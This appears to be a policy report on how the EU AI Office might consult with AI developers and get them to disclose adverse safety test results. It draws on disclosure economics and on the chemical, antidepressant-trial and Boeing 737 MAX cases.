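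Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set the deadlines for the other two documents. A signatory must confirm its safety framework, meaning that it has obtained all the necessary internal approvals, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Among other things, the framework has to say:

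- when the developer will run lighter tests during a model's development;
- how it decides whether a risk is acceptable;
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decision to proceed.

The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. It must justify the developer's view that the risks are acceptable and include all test results relevant to understanding them, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer can leave something out only if national security law requires it.

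A signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Reports of serious incidents have separate deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

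The table applies these rules to a hypothetical model that goes on sale in the EU on 15 June 2027. It assumes that the developer has signed the Code, has no framework yet and uses all the time the rules allow. A developer with a framework already on file would update it.

| Date in 2027 | Filing or event | What consultation can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11 January | Planning; nothing due | Training data, size of the training run, test plan |
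| 11 January | Developer estimates 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, if training has not started |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission | Test plan, choice of outside evaluators |
| 22 February | Last day to confirm the framework | Risk thresholds, timing of interim tests, who can stop a launch |
| 1 March | Last day to give the AI Office the framework | Later updates to the framework |
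| March to mid-June | Training ends and full testing follows; no routine filing due | Further training, safeguards, extra tests, who gets access, release date |
| 15 June | Release; model report or interim report due | Filters and access limits on a model already in use |
| 6 July | Last day for the full report, if delayed | Corrections after three weeks on the market |
| 15 December | Six-month update of the report, for the developer's most capable models | Current safeguards, plans for the next model |

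Between 1 March and 15 June the developer owes the AI Office no routine filing. Consultation is most valuable during those 15 weeks, because that is when the developer learns most about what the model can do and can still act on the results without taking a product away from customers. The AI Office could make a formal request for information during this period, but it would have to know what to ask for.

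The biology result described at the start of this report, which came three weeks before launch, would fall on 25 May in this calendar. The Code bars the developer from proceeding unless the developer itself judges the risk acceptable. If it adds a filter, decides the filter is good enough and says nothing until the report is due, the AI Office hears about the result on the day of release at the earliest. If the developer calls the office in May, officials can ask for another round of attempts to get past the filter while the developer can still change the launch date.

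Disclosure could take even longer if the developer files an interim report first. That report must contain the developer's justification for releasing the model and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, but the detailed test results, the random samples and any reports from outside evaluators can wait for the full version. A developer couldn't honestly justify the release without mentioning the biology result, but officials might not see the underlying data until 6 July. The AI Office should use its discretion to refuse the extra time to any developer that hasn't already shown it the main results.

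### Medical devices and mergers

Regulators in other industries have used advance consultation for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical device makers feedback through pre-submissions before they apply to sell their devices. In EU merger control, companies planning a large merger talk to the European Commission before they file a formal notification, a stage known as pre-notification.

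| | FDA pre-submission for devices | EU merger pre-notification | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The manufacturer | The merging companies | Either side |
| What the company submits | Description of the device, planned studies, specific questions | A briefing paper, then a draft of the notification | Not specified |
| Does the advice bind? | No, but the FDA intends to stand by it if the facts stay the same | No | No rule |
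| Record | Written feedback; the company drafts minutes of any meeting and the FDA can correct them | Confidential talks; the Commission later publishes the notification and its decision | None prescribed |

The FDA's procedure requires the company to do the preparation. Manufacturers ask specific questions, such as whether 200 patients are enough or whether a particular comparison group is acceptable, because asking "Is our plan all right?" yields little useful advice. The FDA answers in writing. A developer could put similar questions to the AI Office, such as whether 50 hours of expert attempts to defeat a filter would be enough and which version of the model the experts should test.

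American drug regulation goes further by letting a company obtain a written agreement with the FDA on the design of its main clinical trials. Once the trials have begun, the FDA can depart from the agreement without the company's consent only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. This gives the company some certainty while still allowing the FDA to respond to bad news. An AI agreement would need a broader exception, because knowledge about how to test models changes faster than knowledge about how to run drug trials.

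Merger control shows how long consultation before filing can become. The Commission has 25 working days for its initial review of an ordinary merger, and the clock starts only when the notification is complete. Its 2004 best-practice guidance recommends contact at least two weeks before filing, but in complicated cases the talks often last for months because neither side wants the clock to start before the main questions have answers. The official review then looks quick, although much of the work has already happened out of public view. Until the formal notification, officials rely mainly on the merging companies' own account and usually don't question competitors and customers. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's account for months could make the same mistake, so it should also talk to outside evaluators during consultation.

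Companies consult under both procedures because they need approval. A manufacturer can't sell a new high-risk device until the FDA approves it, and companies can't complete a large merger until the Commission clears it. An AI developer doesn't need permission to release a model in the EU, so it has less reason to start a conversation that might go badly. The AI Office can make silence less attractive by sending formal requests, but that is a weaker incentive than the need for approval.

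The benefit of consultation is hard to measure. *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications for pharmaceutical drugs submitted to the European Medicines Agency* (Regnstrom et al., 2010) examined 188 applications to the EU's drug regulator, which gives scientific advice much as the FDA does. Approval was strongly associated with following the regulator's advice, but not with merely asking for it.

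This does not establish that good advice works, because companies chose whether to ask for advice and whether to follow it. A company with plenty of money and a promising drug can more easily afford the larger trial that officials recommend, and it might have won approval without asking. The same study found that bigger companies did better, which fits that explanation. An AI study would have the same problem and only a handful of developers to compare. The finding that asking alone made no difference is still a good reason not to measure success by the number of meetings.

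### Practice in 2026

#### Access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. European officials wanted to examine it and were also talking to OpenAI, which in May offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

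The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had approached the Commission with its offer, while the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still could not say whether it would get access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the exchanges with Anthropic good but avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos. By then, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

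Anthropic had also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier then said that the Commission would use the powers the AI Office would gain in August to secure access "if needed".

Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos* relays CNBC reporting in which unnamed sources said that Anthropic had told Brussels it needed permission from the US government. The same sources said that the Trump administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, an obstacle that more meetings in Brussels could not have removed. Anthropic was therefore not necessarily less cooperative than OpenAI.

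Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). The two sides then had to agree how to keep the model secure on the European side. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* notes that the EU still had to set up a mechanism for this. In June the American government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have access and said it would "intensify" the talks (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

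ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) adds that the agency did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. The delay matters because tests of an older model can miss what a newer one can do. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that nobody had said which configuration of Mythos the agency had received, or what would happen if the tests uncovered a serious problem.

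Access came about five weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect, so the threat of formal action may have helped. But the US government had also eased its restrictions in the meantime, and the two possible causes are hard to separate.

Unlike the consultation in the Commission's guidelines, these talks concerned access to finished models, mostly for a cybersecurity agency that doesn't enforce the AI Act. Officials were not advising a developer on the evidence for its next filing. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office gave such advice in private. The Mythos talks show that a regulator can spend months negotiating access to a model. It would be better to agree on standard terms for security, staff access and new versions before the next urgent case.

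#### The requests of 29 August

Of the two sets of formal requests described earlier, only one clearly followed a failure to consult. The AI Office sent that set to more than 30 companies that had stayed out of informal talks, and required them to supply summaries of their training data and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. According to Mondaq, one aim was to help copyright holders find out whether their work had been used in training and, where appropriate, exercise their rights.

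These requests fit the cooperative approach in the guidelines, but all of the companies had also failed to publish the summary that the Act requires. So the AI Office might have written to them even if they had attended every meeting. No one outside the AI Office knows whether any company without a summary avoided a request because it was in talks with the Office.

Nothing public suggests that the developers who received the safety requests had refused to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic had been talking to the Commission for months, though the Commission hasn't said whether either received a request. Consultation probably doesn't protect a developer from formal questions, and it shouldn't. Misleading answers to a formal request carry penalties, so officials may sensibly want important claims made in formal answers, even by a company they trust.

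#### The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

The United States had no comparable filing procedure when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls described earlier only after the release. Miller (2026), in *ENISA and Anthropic Meet Amid Growing AI Trade Tensions*, reports that the department's order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about misuse and national security. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, possibly because a company with millions of online users can't easily establish each one's nationality.

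Thomas calls the approach improvised and says that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought it was working. The negotiations that ended the restrictions took place after customers had started using the model. At that point, the government's available tool was an export control, which regulates who may receive a product but provides little guidance on how to make it safer.

In earlier talks, officials worried about hacking could have asked for smaller remedies, such as a stronger filter, a delay for some features or checks on certain customers. The same restrictions also held up ENISA's access to Mythos, which shows that one government's improvised decision can disrupt another's planned consultation.

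### Objections to informal advice

#### Officials may find it hard to change their minds

Suppose an AI Office expert tells a developer in February that its test plan looks fine. In June the tests turn out to have missed something important. The guidelines don't make the February advice binding, but the developer will naturally say it did what the AI Office wanted. The expert's colleagues may also hesitate to contradict her. The developer could sometimes have a legal argument too, because EU courts protect companies that relied on precise and unconditional assurances from an authority.

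Vague advice would avoid this problem but make the consultation useless. It would be better to give written advice that states the facts it relies on and when it lapses. The guidelines already take a similar approach when a developer argues that a model above the computing threshold poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the developer's information was seriously incomplete or misleading.

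Advice on a test plan could work the same way. It would lapse if the developer got a result that contradicted what it had told officials, and the developer would have to report the result to keep relying on the advice. Officials should also advise only on what evidence is needed. If they tell a developer in advance that a model is safe enough, they share responsibility for a judgment that the Code leaves to the company.

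#### Large companies may get more help

Informal talks favour companies that can pay staff to attend them. A big developer can send lawyers and safety researchers to Brussels every month and learn which arguments work, while a smaller competitor relies on the published guidelines. The AI Office has little time to correct this imbalance because it began enforcement with a team of 36, according to TNW.

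This matters less among frontier developers than in most industries, because training a frontier model already costs a great deal. It matters more for the newest entrants and the wider group of companies under the Act. Some of the 30-odd companies that skipped the informal talks may have had nobody to send. The guidelines offer particular consideration to companies releasing their first high-risk model, and the Code lets small companies ask the AI Office for support with some of its requirements. The AI Office could also publish its answers to common questions without naming who asked. If it tells one developer that a certain kind of biology test is no longer good enough, every developer should hear about it within weeks.

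#### The public can't see what was agreed

Most of what outsiders know about the Mythos talks comes from press briefings and unnamed sources. If the AI Office had accepted weak evidence from a developer in a private meeting, outsiders would have little chance of finding out. The Code doesn't help much, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details.

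The AI Office will have some record. Under the Code, a model report must explain how the developer decided to proceed and whether input from outsiders informed the decision. If officials had asked for another test in May, the report should mention it. But the developer writes the report, and it need not be public.

Publishing full minutes immediately would be a mistake. Attackers could use them to learn how to defeat a safeguard, and developers would stop raising half-understood problems if competitors could read about them so soon. A short record published after the model's release would do less damage. It could give the meeting dates, topics and advice, with dangerous details removed. The FDA similarly publishes redacted minutes of its meetings with manufacturers for many new drugs after approving them. Readers could then learn, for example, that officials had asked for another biology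 test in May and that the developer released the model in June without running it.

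## Why a company might withhold a bad finding

A developer can meet its regulator every month and still leave out its worst test result. Whether it gains by doing so depends on what the regulator concludes from its silence. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for companies that sell products to consumers, and they first concluded that a company shouldn't benefit from staying silent.

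### The argument that silence should not pay

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller with a box of apples. Customers can see from its size that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but he is not allowed to lie. If he says "at least six", customers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. So he does best to give the exact number, even when it is low.

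The same reasoning works with many companies. Suppose every AI developer runs the same safety test and the scores are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If nobody publishes, outsiders assume each model scores 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 has a reason to publish. The silent developers now average 0.25, which gives everyone above 0.25 a reason to publish, and the next average is 0.125. In *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Golding (1982) continues this halving until only the worst product stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

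Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which a salesman or a regulated company chooses which data to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman or company discloses everything. If this described AI developers, a regulator could get every result just by assuming that any missing result was very unfavourable.

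The argument assumes that outsiders know the company has a result and have time to take in everything it discloses. It also assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that companies can keep quiet but can't lie, and that everyone agrees which results are good.

Disclosure usually has a cost, and Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show that a fixed cost is enough to stop the unravelling. With evenly spread scores and a cost of 0.1, every developer scoring below 0.2 stays silent. Publishing might harm an AI developer by showing attackers how testers got past a safeguard, or by informing competitors about its next model. Telling a supervisor in confidence carries less risk of either, so a supervisor should hear about some results that the public never will.

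Audiences can also disagree about what counts as good news. A high hacking score impresses a customer who wants to find flaws in its own software, but it worries a regulator. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) considers why a company that is unsure of its audience's preferences might say nothing.

Milgrom later relaxed the assumption about time. If a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A developer with 300 test results and a regulator that can read only 20 of them are in the same position, even if both behave honestly. The regulator should therefore choose some of the 20 itself, or have them picked at random.

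### When outsiders can't tell whether a result exists

In Grossman's model, customers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped that assumption to explain why managers are reluctant to share what they know about their companies. In his theory, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove that he has none, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no information. Golding's paper had already noted that a company can always claim it never ran the test.

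A silent company can claim it had nothing to report, and this excuse works only because it is sometimes true. A regulator that assumed the worst about every silent company would be wrong about those that really had nothing to report.

#### A worked example

Suppose a model's true safety score is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. With probability q, the developer has a test result that reveals the score; otherwise, it has no result. The regulator knows q but can't tell whether the developer has a result, and the developer wants the regulator to think as well of its model as possible.

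The developer will disclose any score above some threshold x and hide any score below it. A silent developer is then in one of two positions:

- It has no result, which happens with probability 1 − q. Its average score is 1/2.
- It has a result below x, which happens with probability qx. Its average score is x/2.

The regulator's best estimate of a silent developer's score is the average of these two, weighted by their probabilities:

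[(1 − q)/2 + qx²/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qx]

A developer that scores exactly x must do equally well by speaking or staying silent. If silence earned it more than x, it would hide slightly better scores too, and if silence earned it less, it would disclose slightly worse ones. So the estimate has to equal x. Multiplying both sides by twice the denominator gives:

(1 − q) + qx² = 2(1 − q)x + 2qx²

This rearranges to:

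qx² + 2(1 − q)x − (1 − q) = 0

Golding has the same equation in different notation. Its positive solution simplifies to x = √(1 − q) ÷ (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Probability that the developer has a result (q) | Score below which it stays silent (x) | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99% |

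When the regulator is 90% sure that a developer has a result, the developer can hide the worst 24% of possible scores. The regulator then treats a model that scored 0 as if it had scored 0.24. The regulator knows that most silent developers are hiding a result, but not which ones.

The threshold also falls slowly, roughly with the square root of the remaining doubt. Cutting the doubt from 10% to 1% lowers x only from 0.24 to 0.09, and lowering x to 0.01 requires near certainty. The exact numbers depend on the even spread of scores, but Smith shows that under any continuous spread the hidden results, which are the ones a safety regulator most needs, all fall below the average.

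Silence also hurts developers that have no finding to withhold. With q at 0.9, a developer that hasn't run the test has a model with an expected score of 0.5, but the regulator treats it as 0.24. Such developers therefore have their own reason to want a trustworthy record of who has tested what.

#### How well the theory fits

Managers disclose bad news more often than the theory predicts. Smith cites a statistical study that found more company forecasts of bad news than voluntary-disclosure theories can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear lawsuits if bad news comes out late. The theory leaves out both motives because it assumes managers care only about the current share price.

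A developer that expects to deal with the same supervisors for years has similar reasons to be open. But Golding doubts that concern for reputation will lead companies to disclose every bad finding. Outsiders can judge a company only by how often it claims to have no result and how its products turn out later, so a company with a good record can get away with occasionally hiding a finding. An AI developer may release only a few major models a year, so supervisors could take a long time to notice a pattern.

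### Requiring tests and registering them in advance

A regulator can reduce what companies hide by finding out whether results exist, even before it sees them. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that the threshold below which a company withholds news falls as investors become more likely to know whether it has received information.

Requiring a test is the simplest way to do this. If every developer must test its model's knowledge of biological weapons before release, none can plausibly claim to have no result. Registration goes further by having the developer tell the regulator, before a test begins, which model it will test, what it will measure, and when it expects to finish. The regulator then knows if a result is missing. For that test, q is effectively 1, and the unravelling argument works again.

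Registration also makes it harder for a developer to change its criteria after seeing the results. A developer that registered a plan to count any working protocol as a failure can't quietly decide, once it has found three, that only protocols requiring no laboratory experience count.

The EU's Code of Practice already contains a weak form of registration. It requires developers to state in their safety frameworks when they will run lighter tests during development, but it doesn't commit them to a dated list of individual tests. A supervisor could ask for that list in ordinary meetings and update it every month.

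Unplanned findings are harder because a developer can't register them in advance. The internal team in the earlier example, which got a usable biology protocol three weeks before launch, may have just been trying things. A developer can still register the exercise that might produce a finding, such as a two-week effort by five testers, starting on 4 May, to get around the biology safeguards. The regulator then knows to ask on 18 May what they found.

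Officials can also ask directly. In the theory, a company can stay silent but cannot lie, so a sufficiently specific question makes a bad finding hard to conceal. For example, the only honest answers to "Has anyone at the company obtained a usable protocol from this model since 1 March?" are yes and no. Companies may be unwilling to deny a bad result even if they would never volunteer it, and the AI Act penalises misleading answers to formal requests.

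A register has to record more than whether a model passed. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market when sellers choose how to test their own products. A pass tells the regulator little if the developer set an easy standard. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a planner could improve the information in the market by raising the standard. An AI supervisor could also require developers to report the underlying scores, which would show whether a model passed comfortably or only just.

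### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A developer may decide to look less hard for problems if it must hand over everything it finds. This is a risk of requiring disclosure, the obvious response to hidden results.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded, paradoxically, that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary but may not if it is mandatory. If testing is free and disclosure is voluntary, outsiders know that any sensible company will test, because it can hide a bad result. They therefore treat silence as concealment, so the company discloses its results. If the law instead requires companies to disclose every result they have, a law-abiding company that stays silent can't have tested. Its silence no longer looks suspicious, so it may choose not to test.

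In the worked example, an untested model has an expected score of 0.5. Under a fully enforced duty to disclose, the score after testing also averages 0.5, so the developer pays for the test and gains nothing on average. Under voluntary disclosure with q at 0.9, a developer that stays silent gets only 0.24. A developer that can test gains about 0.29 over that on average, because it publishes good scores and hides bad ones.

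*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses a richer theory in which a company sets its price after learning how dangerous its product is. Testing is then useful to the company even if it must disclose the results, so a duty to disclose reduces testing but doesn't necessarily end it. Either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what companies know but leads companies to find out less.

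This argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI safety. It depends on more testing producing more good news, which helps consumers buy products they would otherwise have avoided. A safety regulator mainly needs the bad news. The effect on testing still matters, because a developer can't fix a danger it hasn't found.

Other economists disagree about how serious the problem is. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers free to keep quiet have too much incentive to gather information, since some of it helps them bargain without making anyone better off. He concluded that sellers should be required to disclose what they find. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers do know more at the start. They chose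 the training data and have watched the model's scores rise for months, so they may have a good idea which tests to avoid.

Enforcement doesn't remove the difficulty either. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that companies weigh the penalty for getting caught against the benefit of keeping quiet, even when the law requires them to speak. If so, companies will still withhold many bad findings when the penalty is weak. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, find that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes companies search for less information.

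#### What a duty to test changes

If a company has to run a test, it can't avoid a bad result by staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if governments could regulate testing perfectly, a duty to disclose would have no harmful effect on testing. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. Their example is bicycle brakes, which American manufacturers have to test with a 150-pound rider. The rule doesn't require them to test with a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last.

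An AI rule that required only multiple-choice biology questions would leave similar gaps. A developer could also run the test badly. Models often do better with more attempts, better tools or a more skilled tester, so a developer that wants a low danger score can get one by putting little effort into the test.

A fixed rule can therefore only set the minimum. Supervisors still have to ask for another test when a score looks oddly low or a new risk appears.

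Required tests also have a benefit beyond disclosure. Golding finds that mandatory testing gives companies an incentive to improve their products, because they can no longer hide poor quality. He adds that this benefit must justify the cost of testing. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model, a few more weeks of expert testing will often be worth the cost, although the delay may cost more than the experts do.

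The remaining problem is optional tests, which are often the most revealing. A developer will run more of them if neither it nor its regulator punishes anyone for a bad result. Reduced penalties for self-reporting can help.

### Chemical companies and the 1991 audit

Outsiders usually don't know how many bad findings a company has, so withholding is hard to measure. The American chemical industry is an exception, because in 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to search their own files.

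Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the EPA immediately about any information indicating that one of its chemicals poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty took effect in 1977, but the EPA suspected that companies had left many studies unreported. A company that joined the EPA's Compliance Audit Program agreed to search its old studies and submit any it should already have reported. It would pay a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for most others, up to a total of $1 million. Ordinary penalties, by contrast, could reach $25,000 for each day of a violation.

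About 120 companies signed up and submitted more than 11,000 studies and reports. When the EPA closed the programme in 1996, it collected roughly $22 million in penalties, or about $2,000 per submission.

Companies had kept thousands of potentially adverse findings in their files for up to 14 years, even though the law required them to report such findings. The duty to disclose was not enough on its own, because the EPA couldn't see which studies existed and a company that withheld one was unlikely to be caught.

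The total probably overstates deliberate concealment. Companies and the EPA disagreed about what counted as a substantial risk, and some companies may honestly have thought that a rash in laboratory rats didn't qualify. The penalty cap also encouraged companies to send in doubtful cases, because a company with 167 late animal studies had already reached the $1 million cap and could submit more without further penalty.

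But the audit missed some important findings. In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of failing to report evidence from 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. The agency had obtained that evidence in 2001 from a lawyer suing the company. In 2005 DuPont settled this and related charges for $16.5 million without admitting liability.

Chemical regulation is also consistent with the worry that disclosure rules discourage testing. For decades American law required companies to report bad results but didn't generally require them to test a new chemical before selling it. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that only about 15% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. The law gave companies a reason to avoid looking for bad news, but the figure doesn't prove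 that they did, because the cost of testing could explain much of it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. A toxicology study is a finished document with a title and a date, but an AI developer may run thousands of automated tests in a week and write up only a few, so an audit of old files would be harder to carry out. It would also be less useful, because a rat study from 1982 still applied to the same chemical in 1992, while a ten-year-old AI test would apply to a model that nobody uses, so an AI regulator needs to discover missing results within weeks.

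### Published and unpublished antidepressant trials

Drug trials allow a more precise count because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States have to give the FDA their plans before each trial and the results afterwards, whether or not they publish them. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's files as a complete list and searched the medical journals for each trial. The list contained 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

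| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Companies and researchers published almost every successful trial, but only three of the other 36 in a form that matched the FDA's view. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. The FDA's combined data still showed that each drug worked better than a placebo.

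Grossman, Milgrom and Dye all assume that a company either tells the truth or keeps quiet. The 11 trials in the fourth column don't fit this assumption, because the articles about them were misleading. They typically emphasised an outcome that had turned out well over the one the trial was designed to measure. An AI developer could similarly report that its model refused 99% of harmful requests and leave out that its answers to the remaining 1% included a usable weapon design.

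Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the gap came from companies that never submitted their results and how much from journals that rejected them. Journal editors also prefer positive findings. Either way, the FDA had all 74 trials in its files, while doctors saw a selected 51. This is encouraging for confidential supervision, since companies gave the regulator results they didn't publish. But they had little choice, because the FDA would not approve a drug on incomplete data.

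#### What happened after registration became normal

In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them, and a 2007 American law required companies to register most drug trials and post their results online. In an update published in 2022, Turner and colleagues looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of them positive, and all 15 were published in journals. Of the other 15, seven were published in line with the FDA's view, two were published as if positive, and six remained unpublished. The published results exaggerated the drugs' benefits about half as much as they had for the older antidepressants.

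This is a clear improvement, but registration may not have caused all of it. The earlier study had embarrassed the industry, and companies had faced lawsuits over hidden trials.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a larger change among heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 large trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register the main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. This is most likely because researchers could no longer search their data for an outcome that looked good and present it as the main one. Treatments may also have already improved so much that new ones had less to add.

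Legal duties to report have worked less well where nobody enforced them. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law. Only 41% met the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported by the time of the study. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The register showed which results were missing, but the government had not fined anyone.

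Applying this record to AI calls for caution for two main reasons. Most of the hidden antidepressant trials showed that a drug had failed to help, not that it had hurt someone, and companies may treat evidence of danger differently. A drug trial also has one main question, takes months and costs millions of dollars, so a company can't easily run one without leaving a record, whereas an AI tester can try a hundred variations of a prompt in an afternoon. A register of AI tests would therefore have to cover whole testing exercises and use automatic logs to record any tests run between them.

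### What Boeing told the aviation regulator

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. After faulty sensor readings, it repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

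In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much training airline pilots need. The group had learned about an early version of MCAS that operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to the low speeds that are normal around take-off and landing. One of the technical pilots found this out in a simulator that November and told his colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. Neither corrected the record. The FAA group's 2017 training report left MCAS out, and so did the manuals that American airlines gave their pilots.

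Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the training requirements light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time before flying the MAX. A finding that made MCAS look more important could have triggered that discount across a large order.

A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found other information that Boeing hadn't passed on. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2017, Boeing learned that a warning light for disagreement between two sensors didn't work on most of the MAX fleet. It planned to fix the light in a 2020 software update, and didn't tell the FAA or the airlines about the problem until after the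 first crash.

The FAA couldn't ask about the ten-second test because it didn't know the test had happened, which is an example of Dye's problem. The training group's case is slightly different because Boeing had given it a description that was accurate at the time but became false when engineers changed the software. An AI developer could do this without meaning to. For example, it might tell supervisors in March that an internal agent has no internet access, then let an engineer enable it in May. Supervisors should therefore get a list of material changes since the last meeting, and the developer should have to correct any earlier statements that are no longer true.

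But withholding was only part of the failure, because some information reached the FAA without reaching the people there who needed it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the extension to low speeds, while key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. It is also unclear how much blame belongs to the technical pilots. Prosecutors charged one of them with fraud, and his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

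Boeing's record can't show how often companies withhold bad findings, because investigators went through its files only after two crashes. The FAA also had to certify the aircraft before Boeing could sell it. That requirement gave Boeing more reason to hide a problem than an AI developer has under the EU's rules, but it gave officials an occasion to demand answers.

An AI developer that withholds a bad finding may be less likely to be exposed than an aircraft manufacturer that does the same. After a crash, investigators use the flight recorders to reconstruct what the aircraft did, and they can then ask what its manufacturer knew. If someone uses an AI model to help plan an attack, the police may never learn which model it was. Even if they do, the company's logs may be the only evidence that its testers had seen the same weakness months earlier.

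## What makes a developer willing to share

The threat of punishment does little to make a developer disclose a bad test result that outsiders are unlikely ever to discover. A regulator can also make disclosure less damaging to the developer by keeping the result secret, promising not to use it as evidence, cutting the fine, or asking fewer questions afterwards. These concessions can have downsides for the public, so it matters what the regulator gets in return.

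### Confidentiality

When a regulator keeps a developer's disclosures confidential, attackers and competitors are less likely to learn from them. In exchange, the regulator sees material that no company would publish, such as the prompts that produced a usable weapon protocol.

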